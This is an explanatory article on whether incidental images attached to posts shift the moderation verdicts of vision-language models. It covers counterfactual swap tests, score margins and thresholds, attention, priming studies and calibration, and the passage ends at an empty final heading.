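# Whether Incidental Image Content Changes the Moderation Verdicts of Vision-Language Models

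## What a moderation verdict is and when an image should not affect it

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Human staff cannot check every post against that much text, so platforms rely on software for much of the work. Some of that software now processes images as well as text.

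A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together as input and produces text or a score. In the common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors, and a language model processes those vectors in one sequence with the words of the post and the operator's instructions. A holiday photograph that has no bearing on whether the caption breaks a rule is therefore still part of the computation that produces the verdict. The question is whether the photograph changes the verdict, and if so, by how much and in which direction.

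### The forms a verdict takes

A moderation verdict is the label or thresholded score a system uses to decide whether content breaks a rule. OpenAI's free moderation service builds on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the service's outputs as a yes-or-no flag for the whole submission, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm.

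The scores run from 0 to 1. In the worked example in OpenAI's developer guide, a single frame of a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. That number becomes a verdict only when somebody chooses a threshold. A platform that removes everything above 0.8 would remove the frame, while a forum for film enthusiasts might exempt fiction. The guide advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibrating as OpenAI upgrades the model.

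Thresholds also determine which verdicts an irrelevant image can change. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.50 or more for harassment, and attaching a photograph of a lake adds 0.04 to every score. A post that scores 0.48 without the photograph would then score 0.52 and be removed, but one that scores 0.10 would rise to 0.14 and stay up, so you could not detect the photograph's effect from its verdict alone.

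General-purpose chat models may also refuse to describe or classify an offensive post. If the operator's system treats the missing answer as a sign of harm, the refusal works as a verdict. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that safety guardrails led commercial models to refuse 12.9% of the time in a video-captioning test, which left empty captions.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built UNIVID, a VLM-based system for moderating short videos, and says it has fully integrated the system into its platform. A first stage writes a caption for each video, combines the caption with other signals such as the title and on-screen text, and compares a score for each policy with a calibrated threshold. Videos that exceed a threshold go to a smaller model, which ByteDance trained on a million videos. This model answers either "Approve" or "Violation" with the name of the policy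 broken. ByteDance reports that the system replaced more than 1,000 single-policy classifiers and cut the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%, but the reduction comes from a simulated evaluation and no outside group has confirmed it.

Meta is making the same shift at a larger scale. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that large language models took over roughly half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025. Meta (2026) describes the replacements only as "more advanced AI systems", so it is unclear how many of them accept images as input.

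A verdict is also separate from what the platform does about it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* explains that one model predicts that a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. An image that changes the verdict may therefore get the post deleted, or it may not affect what happens to the post.

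### The swap test

Whether a picture ought to matter depends on the rule, and a counterfactual test makes the question precise. Hold the text and the rule fixed, swap the picture for a bland one, and ask whether the correct verdict changes. Write $y^*(t, v, R)$ for the correct verdict on text $t$ with picture $v$ under rule $R$, and $v_0$ for the bland replacement. The picture is an incidental image when

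$$y^*(t, v, R) = y^*(t, v_0, R)$$

and a probative image when the two differ. "Correct" here means the verdict that a careful reviewer would reach with the rule in hand, whatever a model happens to output. This has a useful consequence. If a model gives two different labels to the same text with two incidental images, at least one of the labels is wrong, and a tester knows this without having to establish which.

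Some incidental images are also suggestive, meaning they hint at a particular answer or mood without being evidence for it. These are most like the primes in psychology experiments, where one stimulus influences the response to another. Images that someone has engineered to mislead a model, for instance by altering pixels or hiding instructions, are a different problem.

A platform might remove posts that demean an identifiable private person or threaten violence, but allow general grumbling. If a user posts "Some people are too stupid to be let out of the house" with a photograph of a mountain lake, the post insults nobody in particular and stays up. The photograph is incidental because replacing it with a plain grey rectangle would lead to the same result.

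Now the user attaches a photograph of a neighbour, with her face clearly visible. The photograph is evidence that "some people" refers to her, so the post demeans an identifiable private person and should come down, even though its text has not changed.

The case is closer when the picture shows a hunting rifle hanging on a wall. The rifle identifies no one, so the verdict under the clause about demeaning people stays the same. The sentence contains no threat, and neither does the picture. Most reviewers would probably leave the post up, which makes the rifle a suggestive image, one that brings violence to mind without showing that the user intends any. But if the sentence were "Some people had better stay in the house tonight", which is only a grumble without the picture, a reviewer who saw the rifle could reasonably remove the post as a threat. Whether a picture is incidental therefore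 depends on the text it accompanies and the rule being applied.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 8,444 pictures with several written actions. Annotators rated how morally acceptable each action was and marked whether the text, the image or both had decided the rating. One picture shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place by day. Annotators used both picture and text to judge accepting an opened bottle of water from the older stranger, because the visible circumstances made a risky-sounding act ordinary. They relied on the text alone to judge pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle. Across all 21,977 actions, the text alone decided about 18% of the ratings. That share is weak evidence about ordinary social media posts, since the researchers generated the pictures to fit the situations and asked about morality instead of platform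 rules. The labelling method would still be easy to apply to moderation.

An image can justify a higher score without changing the correct label. An explicit death threat already breaks the rule without a photograph of the victim's front door, but the photograph is evidence, so a higher score would be reasonable when it is attached. Anyone who compares scores instead of labels should leave such pairs out of the test.

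### Why ignoring images does not solve the problem

A platform could avoid this difficulty by judging insults on their text alone. OpenAI comes close to doing this. Its guide marks harassment and hate as "Text only" categories, and a picture submitted without text scores 0 on them. The guide doesn't specify whether a picture submitted with text can still change the harassment score. If a platform strictly judged only the text, it would ignore the neighbour's photograph, and the post that demeans her would stay up.

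Multimodal implicit toxicity is the general name for such cases, in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but harmful together. In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,100 examples and sorted them by how the harm arises. For example, telling jokes becomes offensive when the picture shows people in mourning. The words "odd clothing" become an ethnic slight beside a picture of traditional costume, and a suggestion to follow someone reads as stalking beside a picture of a shadowy figure. Half of the examples are statements of the kind people post, and half are questions to a chatbot.

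To make most of the items, the researchers had GPT-4o list harmful behaviours and split each one into a text and an image description that would each pass as safe alone. An image generator produced the image from the description. GPT-4o then checked the text, the image and the combination, revising them until the harm appeared only in the pair, and human annotators reviewed every item. Because the researchers built the items to have this property, the dataset shows that such posts can exist in quantity but not how common they are. The researchers also found that existing moderation services and guard models (models trained to give moderation verdicts) did worse on implicit toxicity than on explicit toxicity.

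Facebook researchers had built a test around the same idea in 2020. Their Hateful Memes dataset contains what they called benign confounders, which are copies of a hateful meme made harmless by replacing either the picture or the caption. Their paper gave a milder example, the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a photograph of a skunk but would be a compliment over a bunch of roses. A classifier that ignores pictures has to give the same answer to a hateful meme and a copy with only the picture replaced, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that ignores captions fails in the same way when only the caption is replaced.

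Benign confounders apply the swap test to probative images, where changing the image should change the label. Changing an incidental image should leave the label the same. A fair evaluation needs both kinds of image, because a model that ignores every image passes any test made only of incidental ones, and a model that overreacts to every image can do well on a test made only of confounders. Current VLMs do sometimes give images too little weight. When Park and colleagues removed the image, the models' moral ratings rarely changed, even in cases where the models' written reasons had appeared to depend on it.

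### When people disagree about the image

The swap test assumes that somebody knows the correct verdict. Suppose a user writes "What a lazy lot" above a photograph of football fans under a national flag, on a platform that bans attacks on people for their nationality. One reviewer thinks the flag identifies the target and removes the post. Another leaves it up, reasoning that every international match is full of flags and that the remark is about a dull game. The first reviewer treats the picture as probative and the second treats it as incidental. If the rule required the text itself to link laziness to nationality, the second reviewer would be right. If it banned "attacks based on nationality" without further detail, either verdict would be defensible.

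Reviewers from different cultures can also disagree. Cui and colleagues give the example of bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding, which is deeply offensive where people associate the flower with mourning and unremarkable elsewhere.

Annotators in the study by Park and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.71 on whether text, image or both had decided their judgement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When three annotators gave three different answers, the researchers marked the item as ambiguous and excluded it from the test of models' reasons. The closest figure for actual moderation comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand under Bluesky's own categories. Their agreement was 0.81 on a similar scale, but it concerned the verdict on the whole post, not the role of the image.

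The models in that study were weaker on insults. Even with the full policy in their instructions, two VLMs disagreed over posts that one labelled "rude" and the other labelled safe. The first model's explanations more often cited the definition of rudeness, and the second's more often cited the exceptions. Bluesky leaves the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators, and does not publish the rules they follow. Detail in the written rule does help, since adding it to the instructions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. So if a tester gives a model only the word "harassment" and finds that pictures change its answer, the result may be due more to the missing rule than to the pictures.

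Some cases have no correct verdict without more information. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 elementary rules and sorted image-text cases into two groups. A case is decidable if the rules and the visible evidence lead to one outcome. It is underdetermined if a missing fact, such as the intended audience or the purpose of the post, could change the outcome. For example, a picture of a wound might break the rules if posted to shock people but be acceptable if posted to teach medicine. The ten VLMs they tested had trouble telling the two groups apart. The best scored 64.5 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both groups equal weight. The cases cover nudity, dangerous behaviour and injury but not insults, so the models might score differently on insults. The distinction still applies to the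 football post, which is underdetermined under the vaguer rule, so a change of verdict there is weak evidence that an image has misled a model.

### Three reasons a verdict can change

Even with a clear rule and an incidental image, a changed label can have more than one cause. The presence effect is a change in output caused by attaching any image, and testers measure it by comparing the text alone with the text plus a bland picture. The content effect is a change that depends on what the image shows, and testers measure it by comparing the same text with two different images, such as a lake and a rifle. If they instead compare the text alone with the text plus a rifle, they cannot tell whether the rifle changed the label or any photograph would have.

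The third cause is ordinary instability. Many models choose their words partly at random, so an identical post can get a different label on a second run. When building their dataset, Lu and colleagues put each case to two models twice, and took disagreement among the four answers as a sign that the case might be unstable or ambiguous and needed an expert. The posts whose labels change between runs tend to be borderline, and a slight influence from an image can also change the label of a borderline post. A study therefore has to measure instability on the same posts it uses to measure the image's effect.

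In an invented example, a tester runs 1,000 borderline posts twice as text alone, and 30 labels differ, a change rate of 3%. Between text alone and text with a grey rectangle, 70 labels differ. Between text with the grey rectangle and text with the rifle, 90 differ. Both image comparisons exceed the 3% from repetition, so there is some sign of a presence effect and of a content effect. Even a grey rectangle has some content, though, so a careful tester would try several bland pictures. If 75 of the 90 posts changed from "allowed" to "violates" and 15 changed the other way, the rifle made the system stricter by a net 60 posts in 1,000. If the 90 had split evenly, the change rate would still be 9%, but the number of posts removed would stay the same, because 45 would be newly removed and 45 newly allowed.

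## How an unrelated image reaches the verdict

An incidental image usually stays in the computation up to the verdict because the common VLM design has no component that checks whether the image is relevant.

### From picture to answer

The software first cuts the picture into small square patches. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 576 patches. The vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors that represent what each part of the picture shows. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) describes a typical design in which a component called a projector maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents words, producing visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word, so one photograph can take up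 far more of the input than the text posted with it.

The encoder and projector receive only the image. They produce the same tokens for a photo of a mountain lake whether the caption is a recipe or a death threat, so neither can discard the image for being irrelevant to the caption.

The language model then runs the visual and text tokens through the same stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. The model computes a score $s_j$ for each token $j$ that the current token can draw on, then converts the scores into weights:

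$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the image tokens receive some share of the attention, which leaves less for the words. A model could score an unrelated picture so low that its share was close to zero, but it would have to learn to do so.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the moderation system compares the probabilities of "violates" and "allowed". If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the image can also affect the verdict through that reasoning. In a system like ByteDance's UNIVID, which first captions each video, an incidental image can affect the verdict through the words in the caption.

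Wang, Wang and Ding tested whether language models discard pictures that don't fit the question. They gave 13 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions paired with pictures from different questions. A simple classifier could identify the mismatched picture's category from the visual tokens 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so the picture's content had passed through the projector. The models' accuracy was a median of 5.0 percentage points lower with the mismatched pictures than with no picture. Replacing the visual tokens with random noise lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points.

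The questions in that test were about pictures, though. Answering from the wrong picture isn't quite the same mistake as changing a moderation verdict on a sentence because of a picture of a lake. The experiment is good evidence that an unrelated picture's content affects the answer, but weaker evidence about how much it would affect a judgement of text.

Training gives VLMs little practice at ignoring a picture. Developers train them largely on pictures with matching captions and on questions about pictures. The picture nearly always helps to predict the right words in this data, so training rewards the model for using it. Some developers also include text without pictures, which teaches a model to answer when there is no picture, but not to ignore one that is there.

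*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers gave an older VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B, science questions that need no picture. The model answered 62.4% correctly when the attached image was random pixels and 56.4% when it was an unrelated photograph. Further training on ordinary picture questions left the gap at about 6 points, but training that included mismatched pictures reduced it to 1.4 points.

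That training also included questions from the same source as the test, which probably explains why the model's overall scores rose too. The benefit only partly carried over to new kinds of image. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, initially lost 16.6 points when the unrelated image was an app screenshot, and it still lost 4.4 after training on mismatched images that did not include screenshots.

### The margin and the threshold

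The probabilities of the two answers combine into a single number, the margin:

$$m = \log P(\text{violates}) - \log P(\text{allowed})$$

A positive margin means "violates" is the more probable answer. If the system scores only these two answers, the score for a violation is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

Suppose a photograph adds 0.3 to the margin of every post. A post that scores 0.45 without the photograph has a margin of $\log(0.45/0.55)$, or about −0.20. The photograph raises the margin to +0.10 and the score to about 0.52, so a platform that removes posts that score 0.5 or higher now removes this one. A post that scores 0.05 without the photograph has a margin of −2.94. The photograph raises the margin to −2.64 and the score to only about 0.07, so the post stays up.

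With a threshold of 0.5, this photograph changes the verdict only on posts that scored between about 0.43 and 0.50 without it. With a threshold of 0.8, that range is about 0.75 to 0.80. The change rate therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how many posts score close to the threshold. The same model and photograph could produce a high change rate on a collection of borderline posts and a very low one on a random sample from a platform.

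### What irrelevant text does to questions about pictures

The most detailed measurements of such shifts come from the reverse case, where the picture contains the evidence and the added text is irrelevant. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) tested four VLMs on yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether an object was present. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and the four question sets contained about 30,000 items in total.

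Each model answered every question in three versions. One had only the picture and the question. Another added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the third introduced the same sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image". The researchers removed words such as "yes" and "no" from the sentences, and used an image-text matching model to discard any sentence that matched the picture.

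They computed the margin as above, with "yes" and "no" in place of "violates" and "allowed". The margin with the added text, $m_c$, turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, $m_0$:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

This relation is affine. A slope $a$ between 0 and 1 shrinks every margin towards zero, and a negative $b$ moves every margin towards "no". For LLaVA on questions about whether an object was present, with the "possibly related" wording, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. The line accounted for about 90% of the variation in the margins.

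With those values, a weak "yes" with a margin of 1 becomes 0.55 − 1.05 = −0.50, which is a "no". A strong "yes" with a margin of 4 falls to 1.15 and stays a "yes". A "yes" changes to a "no" if its original margin is below $-b/a$, or about 1.9. At that margin, the model would otherwise have answered "yes" with a probability of 0.87, but now it is equally likely to give either answer. Consistent with this, the changes were concentrated among the less certain answers. In the group of questions with the smallest margins, 42.2% of answers changed, compared with 0.1% in the group with the largest.

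Across all models and question sets, the unrelated sentence alone changed between 2.3% and 20.5% of answers. With the "possibly related" wording, the range was 2.3% to 42.0%. The 42.0% came from Qwen2-VL-7B on a general test of perception and reasoning, where the same sentences without that wording changed only 4.3% of answers. Nearly all of these changes were from "yes" to "no".

The rates for LLaVA are less certain than the others. The main results give 2.3% for the object questions with the "possibly related" wording, but a later analysis gives 16.5%. The figures probably differ because the first is based on the model's written answers and the second on the sign of the margin.

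Shrinking a margin cannot change its sign, so shrinkage alone could not have changed any of these answers. A constant shift without shrinkage, fitted to LLaVA's margins, explained 76% of the variation on new questions, compared with 92% for the full line. But reversing the constant shift restored the original answers almost as well as the full correction, cutting the change rate from 14.5% to 5.4%, compared with 5.0%. Shrinkage would matter more to a platform with a high threshold. A post with a margin of 1.6 scores 0.83. Multiplying that margin by LLaVA's shrinkage factor of 0.55 would lower the score to 0.71, so a platform that removes posts at 0.8 would leave it up.

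The direction of the shift depended on the answer words. When LLaVA had to answer "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no", the "possibly related" text raised the share of "true" answers on the object questions from 44.1% to 86.6%. Text placed after the question changed more of LLaVA's answers (16.5%) than text placed before it (3.7%). The line introducing a possibly related caption changed 13.5% of answers even when no caption followed it.

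### What carries over to irrelevant images

Wang, Yao and colleagues explain the straight line through the attention weights. If the original tokens keep a share $\lambda$ of the attention once the new tokens arrive, then the output of the attention step is roughly $\lambda$ times the old output plus $(1-\lambda)$ times whatever the new tokens contribute. If the margin responds to this output in a roughly linear way, then

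$$m_c \approx \lambda\,m_0 + (1-\lambda)\,m_C$$

where $m_C$ is the margin that the added tokens would produce by themselves. The slope is the share of attention the original tokens keep, and the intercept is the push from the added ones. The researchers present this as a first approximation and say that it does not establish the full cause.

The derivation does not require the added tokens to be words, so it is reasonable to expect an incidental image to shrink and shift the margins of a text judgement too, but this needs testing. It is safer to expect that borderline cases will again be more vulnerable, because a modest shift can change a verdict only when the margin is already small.

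The numbers do not carry over to images, partly because the added sentences were only 13 to 30 words long, while a picture can add hundreds of tokens. The evidence in a moderation case is also mainly text, and language models have had far more training on text than on pictures. The direction of the shift doesn't carry over either. If the shift towards "no" did apply to images, attaching a picture would make verdicts more lenient when the prompt is "Does this post break the rule?" but stricter when the prompt is whether the post is acceptable. Even that prediction is doubtful, because the shift reversed with "true" and "false".

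None of the four models had more than 8 billion parameters, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. The straight line also fitted some of them poorly, explaining only 42% of the variation for Qwen2-VL-7B on the perception and reasoning test. In more realistic settings, such as dialogue with a mismatched history, margins still roughly followed a straight line, but its slope and intercept varied with the model and task.

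### Models that favour text

One objection is that an unrelated picture beside a written post might have little influence, because several studies have found that VLMs give text priority over images. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models questions about pictures along with accurate or false written descriptions, and found that the models tended to follow the text over the picture.

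*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens, using captions with a missing word. In one example, the caption says that some women are playing a game on a beach, and the model has to name the game. The picture shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. A model that relies on the usual associations of beaches will answer "volleyball".

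The researchers also asked the models separate questions about whether soccer was present, who was playing what, and whether the women were playing volleyball. When a model had kept the wrong word it chose from the text alone, four models still recognised the correct activity or object 64% to 93% of the time, but they rejected the misleading alternative only 16% to 30% of the time. The rejection rate was 53% to 61% when the picture had corrected the model's first choice. Models therefore often detected the right evidence in the picture but still gave the answer that the text suggested.

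Across 2,839 captions and five models, the more strongly a model preferred its text-only guess to the correct word, the less likely it was to complete the caption correctly. Fang and colleagues also report that this bias toward the text is harder to observe in stronger models when the conflict between picture and text is simple, so it may be weaker in current systems.

Other studies have found that the preference depends on the task. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 43 models on the Stroop task, in which the name of one colour appears in a different colour. Of these, 37 read the word and named the colour about equally well, but models favoured text when the task involved recognising objects. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) examined inputs that contradict facts a model learned in training. In these cases, models often favoured images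 instead, and the preference varied with the order of the inputs, the dataset and the model family.

Even a model that strongly favours text can change its verdict because of a picture. These experiments mostly measure which source prevails when the two conflict, but an incidental image usually doesn't conflict with the post. In a borderline post, the text supports both answers almost equally, so a slight shift caused by the image can change the verdict. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) includes a case closer to moderation, in which models had to report what a caption said while a picture contradicted it. Almost all of them were less accurate than with the caption alone.

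The large number of image tokens also helps explain how an unrelated image can affect the verdict. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in several VLMs while they answered university-level questions that included pictures. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token received about 33 times as much attention as the average image token, but there were so many image tokens that together they still received 54.4% of the attention.

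Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attention is only a rough guide to influence, because a model can attend to a token without that token changing its answer. Still, their results suggest that attention does not reliably filter out unhelpful pictures. They grouped the questions by how heavily LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text tokens. In the group where it favoured text least, its accuracy was 15% with the picture and 20% without it, so the model gave images relatively more attention where they seemed to lower its accuracy.

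### Three possible explanations

An unrelated image could change a verdict because the model treats it as evidence about the post. A picture of a rifle might raise the margin for "Some people are too stupid to be let out of the house" because pictures in the training data usually relate to the words beside them. Attaching a picture might instead change how often the model answers "violates", whatever the picture shows. Or the picture might disrupt the processing of the text, making the model worse at telling posts that break the rule from posts that don't.

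These explanations make different predictions about what a tester would find:

| Comparison | Image treated as evidence | Shift in answer bias | Disrupted processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle against lake | Higher margin with the rifle | No difference | No consistent direction, though a busier picture may disrupt more |
| Grey rectangle against no picture | Little change | About the same change as with any photograph | Some change, probably less than with a detailed photograph |
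| Direction of changed labels | The direction the picture hints at | Mostly one direction for every picture | Both directions, with more errors overall |
| Different answer words | Same effect on the meaning of the verdict | Direction may reverse | Little difference |

The experiments with irrelevant text support more than one of these explanations. The "possibly related" wording increased the number of changed answers in most cases, as expected if models treat added material as evidence. The reversal with "true" and "false" looks more like answer bias. The shrinking margins are a sign of disruption, and the margins still shrank after Wang, Yao and colleagues subtracted the answer bias that the irrelevant text produced with a blank image. The straight-line formula can therefore describe a mixture of causes, so a good fit does not identify which one is responsible.

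Cai and colleagues found that an unrelated photograph usually reduced accuracy more than a plain black or white canvas did. This counts against a pure answer bias, which should be about the same for every picture, but it fits either of the other explanations. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, came closer to separating those two by asking VLMs to rate how concrete words are or how easily they bring an image to mind. Photographs chosen to match the words raised the ratings, which suggests that the models treated them as evidence about the word. Mismatched photographs generally increased the error without a consistent direction, which suggests disruption. The properties were also harder to recover with probes of the models' internal states when real photographs were present.

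A platform would notice an answer bias in its overall removal figures, but disruption could leave those figures almost unchanged.

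## Priming experiments and the facilitation score

An image can shift a model's margin without changing its label, so a count of changed labels misses part of the image's influence. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied how one word affects the reading of another. People usually read both words correctly, so the psychologists measured response times rather than errors. Researchers later adapted the method to language models and then to VLMs, measuring probability instead of time.

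### Priming in people

Priming is the influence of one stimulus, the prime, on the response to another, the target. In the classic experiment, reported in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students pairs of letter strings, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both strings were real words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were associated, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The researchers swapped partners to make the unassociated pairs, such as BREAD and DOCTOR or NURSE and BUTTER.

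Correct "yes" responses took an average of 855 milliseconds for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated pairs. This 85-millisecond gain became known as semantic priming because it depends on how the words relate in meaning. The same words appeared in both kinds of pair across the group of students, so the gain could not have come from one set of words being shorter or more common. A moderation test can do the same by pairing one set of pictures with one set of posts in different combinations.

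In a second experiment, students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both non-words), and the gain was 117 milliseconds. Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested that looking up one word in memory might excite related words stored nearby, or that moving between distant places in memory might take longer, but they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

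The students answered correctly more than 90% of the time with either kind of word pair. In the first experiment, their error rates of 6.3% and 8.7% did not differ significantly, so semantic priming mainly sped up their answers rather than changing their verdicts.

A prime can also slow a response. In *The Negative Priming Effect*, Tipper (1985) showed people a red line drawing on top of a green one and told them to identify the red drawing and ignore the green. About a second later, they had to name a new red drawing as fast as possible. Naming took 749 milliseconds if the new drawing was unrelated to the one they had ignored, but 797 if it showed the same object. In a later experiment, ignoring a related object, such as a cat before naming a dog, added 31 milliseconds.

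This slowing, called negative priming, seemed to depend on successful selection. The ignored drawing slowed people's next response by 51 milliseconds when they could report the first red drawing afterwards, but sped it up by 52 milliseconds when they could not. Tipper concluded that the mind inhibits an object to ignore it, and that the inhibition lasts long enough to delay the next response. Psychologists still disagree about whether inhibition or memory retrieval causes the delay.

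### From response time to surprisal

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it predicts, so its response time reveals little about priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured probability instead. They tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Their measure was surprisal, which is high when the model considers a word unlikely:

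$$\text{Surp}(w \mid C) = -\log_2 P(w \mid C)$$

Here $w$ is a word and $C$ is its context. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits.

The researchers put a single word in front of a sentence with a gap, such as "I want to become a ___". The target was "pilot", the related prime was "airplane" and the unrelated prime was "table". They defined facilitation as the difference in the target's surprisal:

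$$F = \text{Surp}(T \mid U, C) - \text{Surp}(T \mid R, C)$$

where $T$ is the target, $R$ the related prime and $U$ the unrelated one. Suppose "pilot" has a probability of 0.04 after "airplane" and 0.01 after "table". Its surprisal is 4.64 bits in the first case and 6.64 in the second, so facilitation is 2 bits, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in probability. Both conditions include an extra word, so the score measures a content effect and leaves out the presence effect.

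Misra and colleagues took 2,112 sets of a target word and its primes from a large collection of human priming experiments. They tested each set in 11 sentences, ranging from one that almost any word could complete to others that left little choice. Facilitation shrank as the sentences narrowed the options. This fits the earlier finding that irrelevant text mostly changed uncertain answers, although predicting a missing word is a very different task from applying a rule.

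In the most restrictive sentences, related primes often made the target less likely. For example, in "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger version of BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated word "meteorite". After the closely related word "pork", "bacon" was not among the five most likely words, and "eggs" came first with 0.20. A facilitation score for "bacon" would be strongly negative here. A target's score can fall when a prime makes other words more likely, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

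### Pictures as primes

Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, replaced the prime word with a picture. Their version of facilitation is

$$F = \log P(T \mid C, Pr_1) - \log P(T \mid C, Pr_2)$$

where $T$ is the correct answer, $C$ is the text, $Pr_1$ is the picture under test and $Pr_2$ is a noise image made of random pixels. This is the same subtraction as before, because surprisal is a negative log-probability. The logarithms are natural ones, so a score of 0.69 means that the picture doubled the answer's probability and −0.69 means that it halved it.

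If an answer has several tokens, the researchers average the log-probability over them, which makes scores for answers of different lengths hard to compare. Halving the probability of a one-token answer gives a score of −0.69, but halving the probability of the first token of a two-token answer, with the second unchanged, gives only −0.35.

The priming experiments tested four open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mPLUG-Owl3-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Phi-3.5-vision, on two tasks that need no picture. One task had 13,307 questions about named people and things, such as which position Roman Turek plays (ice hockey goaltender). The other had 1,821 sentences to classify as positive or negative.

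Each text appeared alone, with the noise image, and with three other kinds of picture:

- **Guiding pictures** pointed to the correct answer. For a question, this was a picture from the Wikipedia article about the person or thing named in it. For a sentence, it was an emoji expressing the correct sentiment.
- **Misleading pictures** pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers chose two for each type of question, and used the emoji with the opposite sentiment for each sentence.
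- **Unrelated pictures** came from other questions, chosen at random. For sentences, the researchers used a neutral emoji.

They calculated the probability of each candidate answer directly instead of letting the models write freely, so random word choice cannot explain the differences. A response counted as correct if the right answer was the most probable candidate. The accuracy figures were:

| Task and model | Text alone | Noise | Unrelated | Guiding | Misleading |
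|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: Qwen2.5-VL | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.449 | 0.577 | 0.433 |
| Questions: mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.474 | 0.569 | 0.467 |
| Questions: Llama-3.2 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.597 | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Questions: Phi-3.5 | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.494 | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Sentiment: Qwen2.5-VL | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| Sentiment: mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.861 | 0.920 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.831 |
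| Sentiment: Llama-3.2 | 0.921 | 0.836 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.796 |
| Sentiment: Phi-3.5 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.164 |

In all eight rows, guiding pictures raised accuracy above the text-only level and misleading pictures lowered it below that level. The most extreme case is Phi-3.5 on sentiment. It classified 90.9% of the sentences correctly from the text alone, 99.8% with the guiding emoji and 16.4% with the misleading one.

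### Whether the models' confidence was justified

Yoshida and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the typical gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If 100 answers out of 1,000 have an average confidence of 0.85 but only 70 are correct, that group adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the error.

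A moderation platform that removes posts scoring above 0.8 relies on that score meaning roughly the same thing whether or not the post has a picture. On the entity questions, guiding pictures reduced the error for all four models, for example from 0.163 to 0.076 for Llama-3.2. Misleading pictures increased it for all four, and unrelated pictures increased it for every model except Llama-3.2, whose error barely changed.

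The sentiment results were less consistent. Phi-3.5's calibration error rose from 0.024 to 0.664 with the misleading emoji, so it was usually confident and wrong. Guiding emojis made the other three models more accurate but worsened their calibration. These models tended to be underconfident on this task, and their confidence evidently did not increase as much as their accuracy. The misleading emoji lowered Llama-3.2's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Its confidence fell too, which improved its calibration error from 0.084 to 0.053, so a tester who looked only at calibration would have concluded that the emoji helped.

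### When facilitation and accuracy disagree

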